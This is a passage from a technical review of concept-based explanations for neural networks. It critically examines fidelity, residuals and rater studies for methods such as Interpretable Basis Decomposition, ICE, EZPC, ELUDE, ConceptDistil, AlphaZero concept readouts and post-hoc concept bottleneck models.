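reproduces the network's scores perfectly. For an image with the activations (3, 2, 5) and $b = 0$, the residual would make up 10 of 18 points, or 56% of the score, although it has no effect on how the network tells one image from another.

What matters for fidelity is how much the residual's contribution varies between images. If the analyst keeps the coefficients and adjusts only the constant, then

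$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r \cdot a)}{\mathrm{Var}(w_k \cdot a)}$$

Even a short residual can therefore make the approximation poor. For example, if the weights are (10, 1) and one concept covers the first axis, the residual is about a tenth as long as the weight vector. Suppose the two activations are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 10. They then contribute variances of 1 and 100 to the score, so the R-squared is 1 − 100/101, or about 0.01.

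Even a residual that varies a lot may be harmless if the classes share it. Suppose a second class has the weights (1, 3, 2). The third activation adds the same amount to both scores, so it can't affect the choice between them. Subtracting (0, 0, 2) from every class's weights would remove this residual and leave all the softmax probabilities unchanged. Decomposing the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, here (1, −2, 0), also removes the shared residual but requires negative coefficients.

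The 65.9% also has no chance level to compare it with. A ResNet50 has 2,048 activations at this layer, so if coefficients could have either sign, 660 random directions would on average cover 660/2,048, or 32%, of a weight vector's squared length. The sparse, positive fit of Zhou and colleagues is more restricted, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Running the same procedure with random vectors would have shown how much of the explained part depends on the concepts. With enough vectors, the residual can vanish whatever concepts they are labeled with. For example, a ResNet18 has only 512 activations at this layer, so 660 concept vectors could leave no residual if the fit used all of them with either sign.

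### Rater judgements and later tests

Zhou and colleagues tested whether people found the explanations convincing by showing online raters two explanations of the same prediction and asking which was more reasonable, on a five-point scale. They compared their method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition, with CAM and Grad-CAM, which each produce a single heatmap, and with Network Dissection, which attaches concept names to individual activations. At least 40 raters made 200 comparisons for each network and each pair of methods. On average, the raters preferred Interpretable Basis Decomposition for all four networks.

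In a second experiment, raters compared two explanations produced by the same method for different networks. With Interpretable Basis Decomposition, they found ResNet50 more reasonable than AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18, although the networks had made the same prediction. When they compared ResNet50 with a mirrored copy of itself, they mostly rated the two equal, as they should.

The raters judged how plausible each explanation seemed. If the network really did use an airplane as evidence for "crosswalk", an explanation that said so would seem unreasonable to raters, and one that hid it would look better. The raters also saw at most four heatmaps per explanation, so they could not judge how much of the score the named concepts did not account for.

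Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, tested whether the heatmaps mark regions that affect the network's output. They removed the image patches that each concept's heatmap marked as most relevant, filled the gaps from the surroundings, and measured how quickly the class score fell. For a ResNet18 on seven scene classes, the concept vectors of Zhou and colleagues scored 2.57, where a lower number means a faster fall. Random subspaces scored 3.23, and the method of Chormai and colleagues, which searches for the directions most relevant to the prediction, scored 2.16. The error bars were as large as 0.40, so it is uncertain whether this method outperforms the concept vectors. The heatmaps do seem to locate image regions that matter to the network, but this test would give the same result if the concepts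 had the wrong names.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022) gives some reason to doubt the concept names. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues argue that explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network first learns beds and then uses them to recognise bedrooms, which is implausible if beds are harder to learn than bedrooms. They examined 10 random scene classes and the five concepts with the largest coefficients for each. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself, and for bathrooms and kitchens all five were. The bathroom class scored 43.3 out of 100 for precision, compared with 39.9 for the toilet concept and 11.1 for the bathtub concept.

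This is not decisive, because a network can combine many unreliable cues into a reliable decision. A class could be easier to detect than any of the concepts that contribute to it. Some of the listed concepts are strange, such as shanties and patty for an indoor store, or bicycle and sewing machine for a physics lab. The vectors for these concepts probably respond to something more general, such as clutter or metal frames.

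### Splitting the activations instead of the weights

A class score is the product of a weight vector and an activation vector, so an analyst can also leave the weights alone and rewrite the activations. Zhang and colleagues do this in their invertible concept-based explanations (ICE). They collect the activations at every position of the last feature map, for many images of one class, as the rows of a matrix $V$, and factorise it:

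$$V = SP + U$$

Each row of $P$ is a concept vector, which the method finds automatically. The matrix $S$ holds the concept scores at each position, and $U$ is the leftover. Zhang and colleagues recommend using non-negative matrix factorisation, in which no entry of $S$ or $P$ can be negative. Concepts can then only add to the activations, which suits networks whose activations are never negative.

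For a new image, the method keeps $P$, computes the scores $S$, and multiplies them to get approximate activations. It then passes these through the original head. This works for any head, linear or not, so the analyst can always compare the approximate output with the real one. If the head is linear, the score again splits into a sum:

$$w_k \cdot a + b_k = \sum_i \bar{s}_i\,(p_i \cdot w_k) + \bar{u} \cdot w_k + b_k$$

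Here $p_i$ is the $i$-th row of $P$, and bars denote averages over positions in the image. Concept $i$ has weight $p_i \cdot w_k$. The leftover $\bar{u}$ is part of the image's activations, so it differs for each image, unlike the residual of Zhou and colleagues.

Factorising the activations directly accounts for which activations occur in practice. An activation that barely varies takes up at most one concept. But the factorisation does not depend on the head, so some concepts may represent variation that has no effect on the head's output. Chormai and colleagues make this objection to methods that find concepts from activation statistics alone, and their own method corrects for it by including the network's response.

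Zhang and colleagues tested 5 to 50 concepts per class. When they used the approximate model as the classifier, with at least 30 concepts, it lost 2–5% in accuracy. The model only had to choose among five candidate classes, which is easier than the original task. An approximate model can also predict the same label as the original network while getting the probabilities badly wrong, as Kumar and Ahuja found for this method with five concepts per class.

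Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation and allows negative values, gave higher fidelity than the non-negative version, but people found its concepts much harder to recognise. In a study with 157 participants, Zhang and colleagues highlighted part of an image and asked which of five concepts it belonged to, with each concept shown as a row of example images.

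| Network and images | Non-negative factorisation | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, general photographs | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, general photographs | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

The advantage over PCA was statistically significant in all three cases, but the advantage over clustering was significant only for Inception-V3. So the factorisation with the highest fidelity was the one people understood least. A person also has to look at the examples and name each concept.

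### One concept space for images and class names

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, makes names easier to obtain. It has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and a matching description get similar vectors. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector $v$ with the vector $t_k$ of each class name and picks the class with the largest $v \cdot t_k$. The class-name vectors therefore act as the weights of a linear head, and a user can add a class by typing its name.

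The name of a concept, such as "has feathers", has a text vector too, so an analyst can get concept vectors without labelled images. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, use this in a method called EZPC. They put one concept vector $q_j$ in each column of a matrix $A$ and project both the image and the class name onto all of them. The new score is

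$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} (v \cdot q_j)(t_k \cdot q_j) = v^\top A A^\top t_k$$

A concept contributes a lot if it matches both the image and the class. This is again a linear readout, with concept scores $v \cdot q_j$ and weights $t_k \cdot q_j$.

The new score equals CLIP's score for every possible image and class only if $AA^\top$ is the identity matrix. In that case, adding up the concept vectors with the weights $t_k \cdot q_j$ gives back $t_k$ exactly. This holds for perpendicular concept vectors of length 1 that span the space, but when concept vectors overlap, the sum counts the same direction more than once. In the bedroom example, the dot products of (2, 1) with the vectors for bed and pillow are 2 and 2.2, and using these as coefficients gives (3.76, 1.32) instead of (2, 1). Least squares avoids this error because it takes the overlap into account.

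During training, Ozdemir and colleagues repeatedly rescale all concept vectors to length 1. With $m$ concepts in $d$ dimensions, the diagonal entries of $AA^\top$ then add up to $m$, while those of the identity add up to $d$, so an exact match for all inputs is impossible if there are more concepts than dimensions. The best alternative is $AA^\top = (m/d)\,I$, which multiplies every score by the same factor and keeps the ranking. To preserve the softmax probabilities for a particular set of images and classes, a weaker condition is enough:

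$$v^\top (AA^\top - I)(t_k - t_l) = 0$$

for every image $v$ and every pair of classes $k$ and $l$. Any error that is the same for all classes cancels.

The untrained text vectors are far from meeting this condition. Ozdemir and colleagues tested them on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, using 4,751 concepts suggested by a language model. Without training, accuracy was 1.3% on the 80 classes available for training and zero on the 20 held-out classes. A model that gave every image the same label from among the 80 would do about as well (1/80 is 1.25%). This is probably because the concept vectors point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69. Summing over thousands of them magnifies their shared direction, so the model almost always picks the class name closest to it.

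Ozdemir and colleagues conclude that the raw concept vectors can't reconstruct CLIP's scores, but the failure seems to come from using plain products as weights. The version of CLIP they used has only 1,024 dimensions, so the 4,751 concept vectors very probably span the space. If so, least squares could rebuild every class vector exactly without any training, although it might need thousands of positive and negative coefficients.

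EZPC instead adjusts the concept vectors. One part of the training objective moves the new probabilities closer to CLIP's, and another keeps each concept vector near its original text vector. These two goals conflict. With a very high weight on matching CLIP, accuracy was as good as CLIP's, but unrelated concepts appeared among the top reasons. The table shows the results for a compromise between the two goals, with accuracy given as the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the training classes and the held-out classes.

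| Images | CLIP's accuracy | EZPC's accuracy | Same label as CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 40.8% | 40.3% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 69.3% | 68.2% | 92.9% |
| CUB (birds) | 47.4% | 46.5% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 53.0% | 48.1% | 72.4% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36.2% | 35.2% | 79.9% |

On CIFAR-100, EZPC's accuracy is half a percentage point below CLIP's, but the two models label almost a fifth of the images differently, so EZPC describes CLIP much less exactly than their similar accuracies suggest. Agreement also falls when EZPC uses fewer concepts. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the models agreed on 93% of images with all 4,751 concepts, 89% with 1,000 and 69% with 250.

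It is unclear whether the adjusted vectors still represent the concepts they are named after. Their average cosine similarity with the original text vectors is 0.65, which Ozdemir and colleagues regard as evidence that they keep their meaning. But the original vectors for two different concepts had an average similarity of 0.69, so an adjusted vector is no closer to its own original than the originals were to each other. However, the shared direction inflates all these similarities, and a vector could lose that component and keep its meaning. Images of the indigo bunting, a blue bird, provide more direct evidence. The concept "a blue-gray body" was most active on the bird itself in 96.7% of them, compared with 1.7% for "a red face", but this test covers only one species and two concepts. The top concepts for the cardinal, a red bird, included "a red head" but also "a pack of dholes", a kind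 of wild dog.

Ozdemir and colleagues also ran what they describe as causal tests. For 5,000 images, they subtracted the contributions of the ten most influential concepts from the class score. The predicted label changed for 16.9% of images, compared with 1.4% when they removed ten random concepts. They conclude that CLIP uses these concepts to make its decisions.

The test doesn't support this conclusion, because it subtracts terms from EZPC's sum and doesn't change CLIP. Removing the ten largest terms of a sum is bound to lower it more than removing ten random terms, whether or not the terms correspond to anything in CLIP. A test of CLIP would have to change the image or CLIP's internal activations and measure CLIP's output. The result does help show how much the explanations leave out, because EZPC shows users the top ten concepts for each prediction, and 83% of its predictions stay the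 same without them.

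## Training a linear model of concepts to imitate the network

Rewriting a final layer in terms of concepts requires access to the network's weights, and it is exact only if the head is linear. An analyst who can only run the network can instead record its predictions for a set of inputs and train a linear model of the concepts to reproduce them. This is a form of knowledge distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs.

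The linear model is trained to match the network's own outputs, including its mistakes. In *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) leave out the correct labels because training on those labels would push the linear model towards doing the task well instead of reflecting what the network does.

### The two steps of ELUDE

ELUDE, the method that produced the weights for sky and floor in the indoor/outdoor example, first explains as much as it can with human labels and then looks for what is missing. Let $c(x)$ be the list of 0/1 concept labels for an image and $\hat{y}$ the network's label. In the first step, Ramaswamy and colleagues choose the weights $W$ that minimise

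$$\sum_i \mathrm{CE}\bigl(\hat{y}_i,\; W^\top c(x_i)\bigr) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_1$$

CE is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the readout gives to the network's label. It is 0.22 when that probability is 0.8 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. The second term adds up the absolute values of the weights, which drives the less useful ones to exactly zero. Ramaswamy and colleagues set $\lambda$ by plotting agreement against the number of concepts left and looking for the point where the curve flattened.

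The second step keeps $W$ fixed and adds a remainder computed from the activations $a$:

$$\text{class scores} = W^\top c(x) + V^\top U a$$

The matrix $U$ compresses the activations into $r$ new features without names, where $r$ is the rank of the remainder, and $V$ gives each class a weight for each feature. The second step trains $U$ and $V$ with the same cross-entropy.

The order matters because a joint fit could set all the concept weights to zero. If the head is linear, the network's own final layer, used as the remainder, already reproduces every label. Fitting the concepts first avoids this, but it also credits them with the effects of anything correlated with them. Suppose a network recognises bedrooms by their soft lighting and ignores the bed. The label "bed" still predicts most of its "bedroom" answers, so bed gets a large weight, and the remainder only has to cover bedrooms where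 the label fails. ELUDE therefore separates what the labels can predict from what they can't, but a concept that predicts the network's output may not be one the network uses.

To choose the remainder's rank, Ramaswamy and colleagues first find the smallest rank at which the activations alone can imitate the network. They then subtract the number of concepts with nonzero weights and take a nearby power of two. For a network that sorts scenes into 16 types, the subtraction gave 32 − 29 = 3, but the remainder needed a rank of about 8. They suggest this is because the 29 concepts don't cover all the types.

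The starting figure of 32 is higher than the classifier could need, because a linear map onto 16 class scores has a rank of at most 16. The extra dimensions may still have made training easier. A remainder of rank 16 could hold a complete linear classifier without using the concepts. A remainder of rank 8 has half that rank, so it is a larger addition than it seems when compared with the network's 512 activations.

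### Agreement on scenes

The network was a ResNet18 trained on the Places365 scene photographs. To imitate it, Ramaswamy and colleagues used a different dataset, ADE20k, because people have labelled the objects in its images. They used 11,839 images for training, 3,947 for tuning the settings and another 3,947 for testing. The 112 concepts were the objects and object parts that occurred in at least 150 training images.

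They also trained a linear layer on all the activations to reproduce the network's labels for the same images, and treated its agreement with the network as a ceiling. This shows how well a linear model can imitate the network when it receives the same activations as the head. The best possible rule using only the 112 concept labels remains unknown.

In classifying scenes as indoor or outdoor, a linear model using six concepts matched 95.7% of the network's labels, against an upper bound of 97.7%. But sky, trees and ceilings nearly define the two classes, so a linear model trained on the correct labels instead of the network's would probably agree with the network almost as often.

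With 16 types of scene, the concepts matched only 46.2% of the labels, against a ceiling of 78.0%. The results differed widely between types:

| Type of scene, according to the network | Share that the concept readout also assigned to it |
|---|---|
| Home or hotel | 99.0% |
| Commercial buildings and towns | 93.5% |
| Water, ice and snow | 60.6% |
| Forest, field and jungle | 40.2% |
| Workplace | 14.2% |
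| Shopping and dining | 12.4% |
| Cultural or historical | 6.5% |
| Cabins, gardens and farms | 4.7% |
| Outdoor transport | 3.2% |
| Seven other types | 0% |

The unweighted average over the 16 types is only 21%. ADE20k contains many homes, and the readout probably classifies most indoor scenes as homes, which would explain both the 99.0% and the poor results for workplaces and shops. The seven types it never recovered include the one for mountains, deserts and sky. The concept "mountain" had a nonzero weight for that type, so a missing concept can't be the whole explanation. A type with few examples and a strong penalty on its weights may never get the highest score.

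Adding a remainder of rank 4 raised agreement above 70%, and rank 8 raised it above 75%, close to the ceiling. Ramaswamy and colleagues interpreted the new features by looking at the images with the highest and lowest values. They saw no common theme at ranks 1 and 2. At rank 4, one feature picked out castle-like buildings and another people eating, and at rank 8 there were features for shop windows and golf courses. These names are guesses from a few images, but they suggest concepts that an analyst could add to the list. Heatmaps of the remainder also overlapped less with the labelled objects than heatmaps of the full network did (6.5% against 8.8% on average), as expected if the labelled concepts already account for part of the network's output.

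The full set of 365 scenes was harder still, even with 660 concepts. Of the 121 scenes that the network predicted more than 25 times, 46 had none of their predictions recovered by the concepts, including berths and arcades. The concepts recovered more than 80% of the predictions for only eight scenes, such as bedrooms, kitchens and highways. Adding a remainder of rank 32 raised overall agreement to above 65%, and rank 64 raised it to above 70%.

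### Agreement on birds

Ramaswamy and colleagues also used 112 attributes, such as throat colour and bill shape, to imitate two networks that identify 200 species of bird. The linear model matched 26.6% of the labels from the first network, an ordinary ResNet18. The second network was a concept bottleneck, which first predicts these attributes and then computes the species from its predictions. The linear model matched 29.4% of its labels.

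This is surprisingly low for a network built to classify species by their attributes. The readout used human labels of 0 or 1, whereas the bottleneck uses its own continuous predictions, which may reflect how pronounced an attribute is or carry information about the species unrelated to the attribute (leakage). The weights also differed. For an average species, only two of the ten attributes with the largest weights in the readout were also among the top ten in the bottleneck's final layer.

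Most of the shortfall must come from the labels and the weights fitted to them, rather than from a shortage of data. The training set had only about 17 photographs per species, but these were enough to get above 80% agreement once a remainder was added, with rank 8 for the bottleneck and rank 32 for the ResNet18. The lower rank suggests that the bottleneck's decisions are simpler to complete, but its remainder uses attribute predictions that training had already organised around the species.

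### Why agreement falls as the task gets harder

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts explain a smaller part of a network as its task becomes more complex. Some of the drop in agreement is due simply to the number of classes. A model that always gives the network's most common answer agrees with a two-class network at least half the time, but may agree with a 16-class network little more than 6% of the time. The ceiling on agreement also falls with more classes, but there is still a real decline, since agreement relative to that ceiling drops from 98% for two classes to 59% for 16.

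The ceiling is 78.0%, although a linear layer on the activations could in principle copy a linear head perfectly. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the gap to the change of dataset. The grouping of scenes into types may also contribute. If a photograph gets its type from whichever of the 365 scenes scores highest, each type covers many regions of activation space, and one linear score per type generally can't reproduce their combined boundary.

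The list of concepts limits agreement most on the finer tasks. Knowing that an image contains sky rules out a kitchen but doesn't help distinguish a desert from a golf course. Agreement on the 16 scene types might be much higher than 46.2% with a longer list, so that figure depends on the 112 concepts used as well as on the network.

Yes-or-no labels also discard information. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, fitted readouts to the same kind of network with either human labels or continuous scores from linear detectors, using 16 concepts for indoor/outdoor scenes and 32 for the finer tasks. When they trained the readouts to match the network's full output, continuous scores reduced the average distance from it:

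| Task | Human 0/1 labels | Continuous detector scores |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 4.20 | 0.93 |
| 16 types of scene | 2.95 | 1.26 |
| 20 of the 365 scenes | 4.12 | 2.20 |

The training adjusted the detectors both to recognise their concepts and to imitate the network. Some of this improvement could therefore come from the scores picking up information that is unrelated to the concepts but helps with the imitation, rather than from greater precision.

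ELUDE also discards information from the network, because it trains only on the winning label. In the *UFO* experiments with human labels, training this way raised the distance for the 20 scenes from 4.12 to 60.43. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since this kind of training doesn't tie the readout's confidence to the network's. For indoor/outdoor scenes, readouts trained on the winning label even had a greater distance with continuous scores (15.08) than with 0/1 labels (7.13).

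The choice of target also changed the explanation. With human labels, the three largest weights for "bedroom" were on bed, building and pillow when the readout was trained to match the full output, though the weight on building was negative. When it was trained to match only the winning label, the largest weights were on cap, buffet and saucepan. Across all six combinations of target and type of score, two readouts typically shared just one of their top ten concepts for a class, or two in the indoor/outdoor task. Part of this difference arose because each type of score had its own list of candidate concepts.

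The result also depends on the photographs used for the imitation. In *Overlooked Factors*, Ramaswamy and colleagues imitated one scene network twice with sparse readouts, once on ADE20k and once on Pascal, another labelled collection. For cornfields, the top concepts were field, plant, sky and streetlight on ADE20k, and tire, sky, dog, water and signboard on Pascal. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. For a hockey arena, ADE20k gave grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while Pascal gave only plaything and road. A readout can only use what varies in its own images, and if a collection contains few arenas, chance differences between them can determine the weights. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend images similar to the network's training data.

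Even a readout with high agreement may be hard for a person to apply. In the same work, 125 participants marked which concepts they saw in a photograph, and a readout turned their marks into a choice among four scenes. The test used only photographs for which the readout picked the network's answer when given the correct concept labels. With the participants' marks, the readout picked the network's answer 64.8% of the time for 8 concepts and 63.6% for 32. Participants who instead saw ten example images per class guessed the network's answer 60.0% of the time. The difficulty was in spotting the concepts, as participants found 71.7% of those present with a list of 8 but only 56.8% with a list of 32.

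### Concept weights that change with every input

A fixed set of weights can't express that a head matters more for recognising a standing bird and a wing for a flying one. Chen and colleagues therefore let a second network compute new weights for each image:

$$\hat{s}(x) = \alpha_1(x)\,c_1(x) + \dots + \alpha_n(x)\,c_n(x) + b$$

The concept scores $c_i$ come from detectors, and the weights $\alpha_i$ come from a 152-layer ResNet that receives the original network's activations. Training minimises the squared difference $(s(x) - \hat{s}(x))^2$, where $s(x)$ is the network's score before any softmax.

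This loss does little to determine how credit is divided among the concepts. If an image has concept scores of 2 and 1 and the network's score is 4 (with $b = 0$), the weights (2, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2) all fit perfectly. Chen and colleagues found that the trained models tended to use only a small part of the available concepts.

Their remedy is to add a second loss that pulls the weights towards a rough estimate $w$:

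$$(s(x) - \hat{s}(x))^2 + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{t}}\;\mathcal{L}(\alpha, w)$$

Here $t$ counts passes through the training data, so by the hundredth pass the pull is a tenth as strong as at the start. $\mathcal{L}$ compares only the relative sizes of the weights. The estimate comes from the original network's gradients. When the concepts are filters in the network's last convolutional layer, $w_i$ measures how quickly the score changes with the filter's activation. When separate detectors share activations with the network, Chen and colleagues compute how much a small change in those activations that raises the concept's score would change the network's score. If the change raises the "smiling" score by 2 units and the "attractive" score by 1, the estimated weight of smiling is 0.5.

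The experiments covered two settings. In the first, networks recognised one of six animals, and the concepts were 256 or 512 filters. Each filter responds to a part of the animal, which a person had named from pictures. In the second, a network predicted 40 attributes of faces, and the method explained four of them, each from the other 39. The deviation in the table is the average gap between the two scores, divided by the range of the original network's scores.

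| Target | Network's accuracy | Imitation's accuracy | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, AlexNet | 93.9% | 92.6% | 0.046 |
| Animals, VGG16 | 95.4% | 95.6% | 0.041 |
| Face: male | 98.7% | 97.7% | 0.052 |
| Face: heavy makeup | 92.3% | 88.9% | 0.064 |
| Face: young | 88.3% | 82.0% | 0.088 |
| Face: attractive | 81.5% | 74.9% | 0.096 |

The accuracies are measured against the correct labels, so only the last column measures fidelity to the network. A single extreme score would widen the range and make every deviation look smaller. For the animals, Chen and colleagues chose the imitation's cut-off between "yes" and "no" to maximise its accuracy, which may be why the imitation was slightly more accurate than VGG16.

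The remedy had a large effect on the explanations for animals. Chen and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the contributions were spread. If they used natural logarithms, the average entropy for VGG16 corresponds to about 81 equally important filters out of 512 without the remedy and 377 with it. For faces, the figures are about 23 and 25 out of 39, so there was little collapse to correct.

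But the remedy hardly changed how well the imitation matched the outputs, so fidelity could not be used to tell which explanation was better. For VGG16, the deviation was 0.036 without the remedy and 0.041 with it, and for AlexNet it was 0.050 and 0.046. In a separate test for dogs, Chen and colleagues switched off the filters for one part, such as the eyes, and measured how far the original network's score fell. The average error in the parts' contributions, as a fraction of the network's average score, was 0.164 without the remedy and 0.089 with it. This favours the corrected explanation, but the improvement may come largely from the gradients used as the rough estimate. A comparison with the gradients alone would show whether the second network adds anything.

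### Whether such an explanation is still linear

The explanation for a single photograph is a sum, so a person can see how much each concept contributes. But the weights can depend on anything in the image, so the explanation is not a linear model of the concepts across photographs.

In principle, one irrelevant concept would be enough to imitate any network. If every image had a score of 1 for "has a tail", the second network could output $s(x) - b$ as its weight and match the original exactly, even if tails had nothing to do with the classification. High fidelity is therefore weak evidence that the concepts matter.

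The weights also lack the meaning they have in an ordinary linear readout, where a weight of 2 means that one more unit of the concept adds 2 to the score. Suppose the network multiplies two concept scores, 2 and 3, to get 6. The weights (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1.5, 1) all produce 6, but the first concept's contribution is 6, 0 and 3 respectively. We can't use any of these contributions to predict the effect of changing the first concept, because both weights could change too. A gradient at least describes the effect of a small change.

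Chen and colleagues interpret the remaining deviation as the part of the network that the concepts can't represent. But the deviation also depends on how well the second network learned, since flexible weights could make up for almost any missing concept. Adding concepts reduced the deviation in their face experiments, so the weights weren't fully making up for the missing concepts. To measure how much the concepts contribute by themselves, an analyst could fit one fixed set of weights to the same scores and compare its fidelity with that of the flexible version.

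### ConceptDistil and fraud detection

Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptDistil*, applied a similar design to online purchases. They imitated a finished model instead of building concepts into it because their best model caught more fraud than one that had to decide through concepts. When each flagged 5% of legitimate purchases, the best model caught 68.31% of frauds and the concept-based one caught 60.59%. The best model was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Distillation needs only a model's outputs, so it works for trees as well as for neural networks.

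The imitation uses six concepts: good customer history, high-speed ordering, suspicious delivery, suspicious device, suspicious email and suspicious items. One part predicts the probability that each concept applies, and another computes a weight for each concept from the purchase details. Fraud analysts labelled only 2,643 transactions by hand. Bento and colleagues trained simpler models on most of these labels, then used those models to label the 460,000 transactions in the training sample.

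A softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so the predicted fraud score is a weighted average of the concept probabilities. This suits the suspicious concepts better than good customer history, which was about twice as common among legitimate purchases as among frauds (27.85% against 14.29%). A good history should lower the fraud score, but its contribution can never be negative. The linear model can lower the score only by shifting weight to concepts with low probabilities.

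Bento and colleagues define fidelity as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two fraud scores. They compared three training methods against a neural network that imitated the original model without using concepts. The last column shows how well the concept predictions matched the analysts' labels in the LightGBM experiments; chance is 50%.

| Imitation | Fidelity to LightGBM | Fidelity to a neural network | Concept quality |
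|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 93.31% | 98.44% | – |
| Concepts and weights trained together | 91.43% | 97.10% | 76.43% |
| Concepts trained first, then frozen | 88.07% | 94.73% | 78.12% |
| Trained together, but imitation can't alter concepts | 87.20% | 95.26% | 76.28% |

The percentages make the differences look small, but the neural network's average error almost doubled, from 0.016 without concepts to 0.029 with them. The results also lack a constant prediction as a baseline. If half of the original scores were 0.05 and half were 0.25, always predicting 0.15 would give a fidelity of 90%.

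Training everything together gave the best fidelity of the three versions with concepts, but lower concept quality than training the concepts first. Bento and colleagues call this task contamination, because training the concept scores to help with imitation changes what they measure. With frozen concepts, the average error for LightGBM rose from 0.086 to 0.119, so part of the higher fidelity seems to depend on letting the scores measure their named concepts less accurately.

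### AlphaZero's evaluation in human chess concepts

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, provides an example with a nonlinear head. Its value head estimates the outcome of a game from the current position, on a scale from −1 to 1. The head consists of a convolution that sets negative results to zero, a linear layer, and the function tanh, which squeezes any number into that range. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, approximated its output $v$ with

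$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w_1 c_1 + \dots + w_n c_n + w_0)$$

This readout is linear until the final tanh. If each extra queen added 1.8 to the sum, one extra queen in an otherwise equal position would give a value of about 0.95, and two would give about 0.998. The second queen would add as much to the sum as the first but raise the value by only about 0.05, because tanh stays below 1.

Ordinary code computes the concepts from the position on the board, not from the network's activations, so there are no errors from concept detectors. McGrath and colleagues fitted the weights to 100,000 positions from a database of human games by minimising the absolute difference between $\hat{v}$ and $v$. They repeated this for versions of the network saved at different points in training, to see when each concept began to matter.

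The first set of concepts consisted of the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights, expressed in pawns, were close to the values chess players commonly use. Any accurate predictor of results would probably yield similar weights, because extra pieces help to win games, so the network could produce them without counting pieces.

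The second set came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with an evaluation function designed by human programmers. It consisted of material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space, each divided by its standard deviation so that the weights were comparable. Material and space had weights clearly different from zero after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility did after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially from 32,000 steps onward. Imbalance had a small weight at 32,000 steps, but it soon returned to about zero.

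Other evidence fits this sequence. A linear model could recover imbalance from early layers of the network but not from the last layer before the value head, which is consistent with the head not using it directly. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games between different versions before seeing the other results. The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 in all 100 games, and Kramnik thought this was because it evaluated material better. He thought the version from 64,000 steps improved on the one from 32,000 mainly in how it handled king safety.

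The main text reports the readout's weights but not its R-squared or test error, so it does not show how well the human concepts predict AlphaZero's evaluation. The R-squared values it gives are for models that work in the opposite direction, predicting individual chess concepts from the network's activations.

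## Retraining the final layer on concept scores

An analyst can also train the readout on the correct labels instead of the network's predictions. In a post-hoc concept bottleneck, the analyst freezes the network up to a chosen layer, usually the penultimate one, and replaces the rest with a new linear layer that takes concept scores as input.

The result is a second classifier that shares the first one's lower layers. Most papers compare the accuracy of the two and don't measure how often they give the same label. For example, *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) reports an accuracy of 76.70% for a network that identifies bird species and 75.79% for a readout built on it. With these accuracies, the two could agree on anywhere from 52.5% to 99.1% of the photographs. When the birds appeared against other backgrounds, each classifier was right 69.83% of the time, but they may have made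 different mistakes. The two probably agree often, since both start from the same activations, but the training doesn't reward the readout for repeating the network's errors.

### Building a post-hoc bottleneck

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced the method in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They find each concept vector $v_i$ with a linear classifier, from 50 images with the concept and 50 without, and divide the projection onto it by its squared length:

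$$c_i(x) = \frac{v_i \cdot g(x)}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}$$

With the vectors fixed, they choose the weights $W$ and constants $b$ that minimise

$$\text{average of } \mathrm{CE}\bigl(y,\; W c(x) + b\bigr) \;+\; \lambda\bigl[\alpha \lVert W \rVert_1 + (1-\alpha)\lVert W \rVert_2^2\bigr]$$

where $y$ is the correct label and CE is the cross-entropy, as in ELUDE. The penalty is known as the elastic net. Its first part is the penalty that ELUDE uses, and its second part spreads weight across concepts that tend to appear together instead of picking one of them arbitrarily.

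Training on the class labels can't alter the concept vectors, which avoids the task contamination that Bento and colleagues describe. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that when training also adjusted the concept scores to help identify bird species, the accuracy of a linear classifier on those scores rose from 43% to 55%, but the accuracy of the concepts themselves fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

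The table gives results for four tasks. For photographs, the measure is accuracy. For skin lesions, it is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Concepts | Original | Concepts only | With residual predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 170 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 112 | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
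| Skin lesions, first collection | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, second collection | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

With eight concepts, the readout keeps 97% of the original model's advantage over chance on the first collection of skin lesions. The weights are also consistent with medical knowledge, since irregular streaks and blue-whitish veils count towards malignancy and regular streaks count against it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the readout as matching the original on both collections, but it keeps only 74% of the advantage on the second.

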